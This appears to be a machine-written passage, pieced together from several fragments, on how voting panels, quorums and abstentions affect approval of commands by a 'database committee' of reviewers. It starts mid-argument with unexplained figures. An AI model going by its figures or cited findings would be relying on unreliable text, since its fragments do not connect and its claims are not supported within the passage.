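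The method also misses most of the panel's errors, since 370 of the 569 came with a lead of three votes or more. When a program was faulty and the vote wasn't close, the panel accepted it 39% of the time. A committee that guards against harmful actions would also have to check some commands that its reviewers approve by a wide margin.

Checking after every disagreement would take a lot of work in a large panel. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that the majority of 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, is correct more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases.

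When reviewers can abstain, the vote count alone doesn't show whether a result is close. A 3–0 approval on a panel of seven would have been reversed if all four abstainers had voted against. It is safer to check the result whenever the lead is no larger than the number of abstentions.

### The default when too few take part

Many organizations require a quorum. Flamand and Troumpounis (2014), in *Participation quorums in costly meetings*, note that a meeting without one has to postpone its decisions. On the database committee, a quorum can cause an objection to help a command pass. Suppose 51 of the 101 members must vote, and 40 have approved and 10 have objected. The command can't run because the committee is one vote short of a quorum. If another objector writes its case, its vote completes the quorum and the command runs by 40 votes to 11.

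*Accord* requires two-thirds of the jurors to disclose their votes. If too few do, the absent jurors lose collateral and the system draws a new panel of the same size. After three failed draws, it returns the fees and issues no ruling. A group of more than a third of the panel can therefore prevent a ruling by staying silent, but its members lose collateral each time.

A better default for the database committee is to run a command only if a majority of all members approves it. Abstentions then have the same effect as votes to block, so objectors don't need to write anything. Members who favour approval still vote because it takes them no effort, so the committee decides exactly as it would under full turnout. With 101 members, an unsafe command that 40% favour on average passes only about 2% of the time, while a safe command that 60% favour on average passes 98% of the time.

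This works only while approving has no cost. If the company also required a written case for approval, only the approvers with zero cost would write one. When the command is safe, that is about 10 of the 101 members, so almost no command would ever run. Blocking by default is also wrong when delay causes damage, for instance when the command would stop a fault that is already deleting records.
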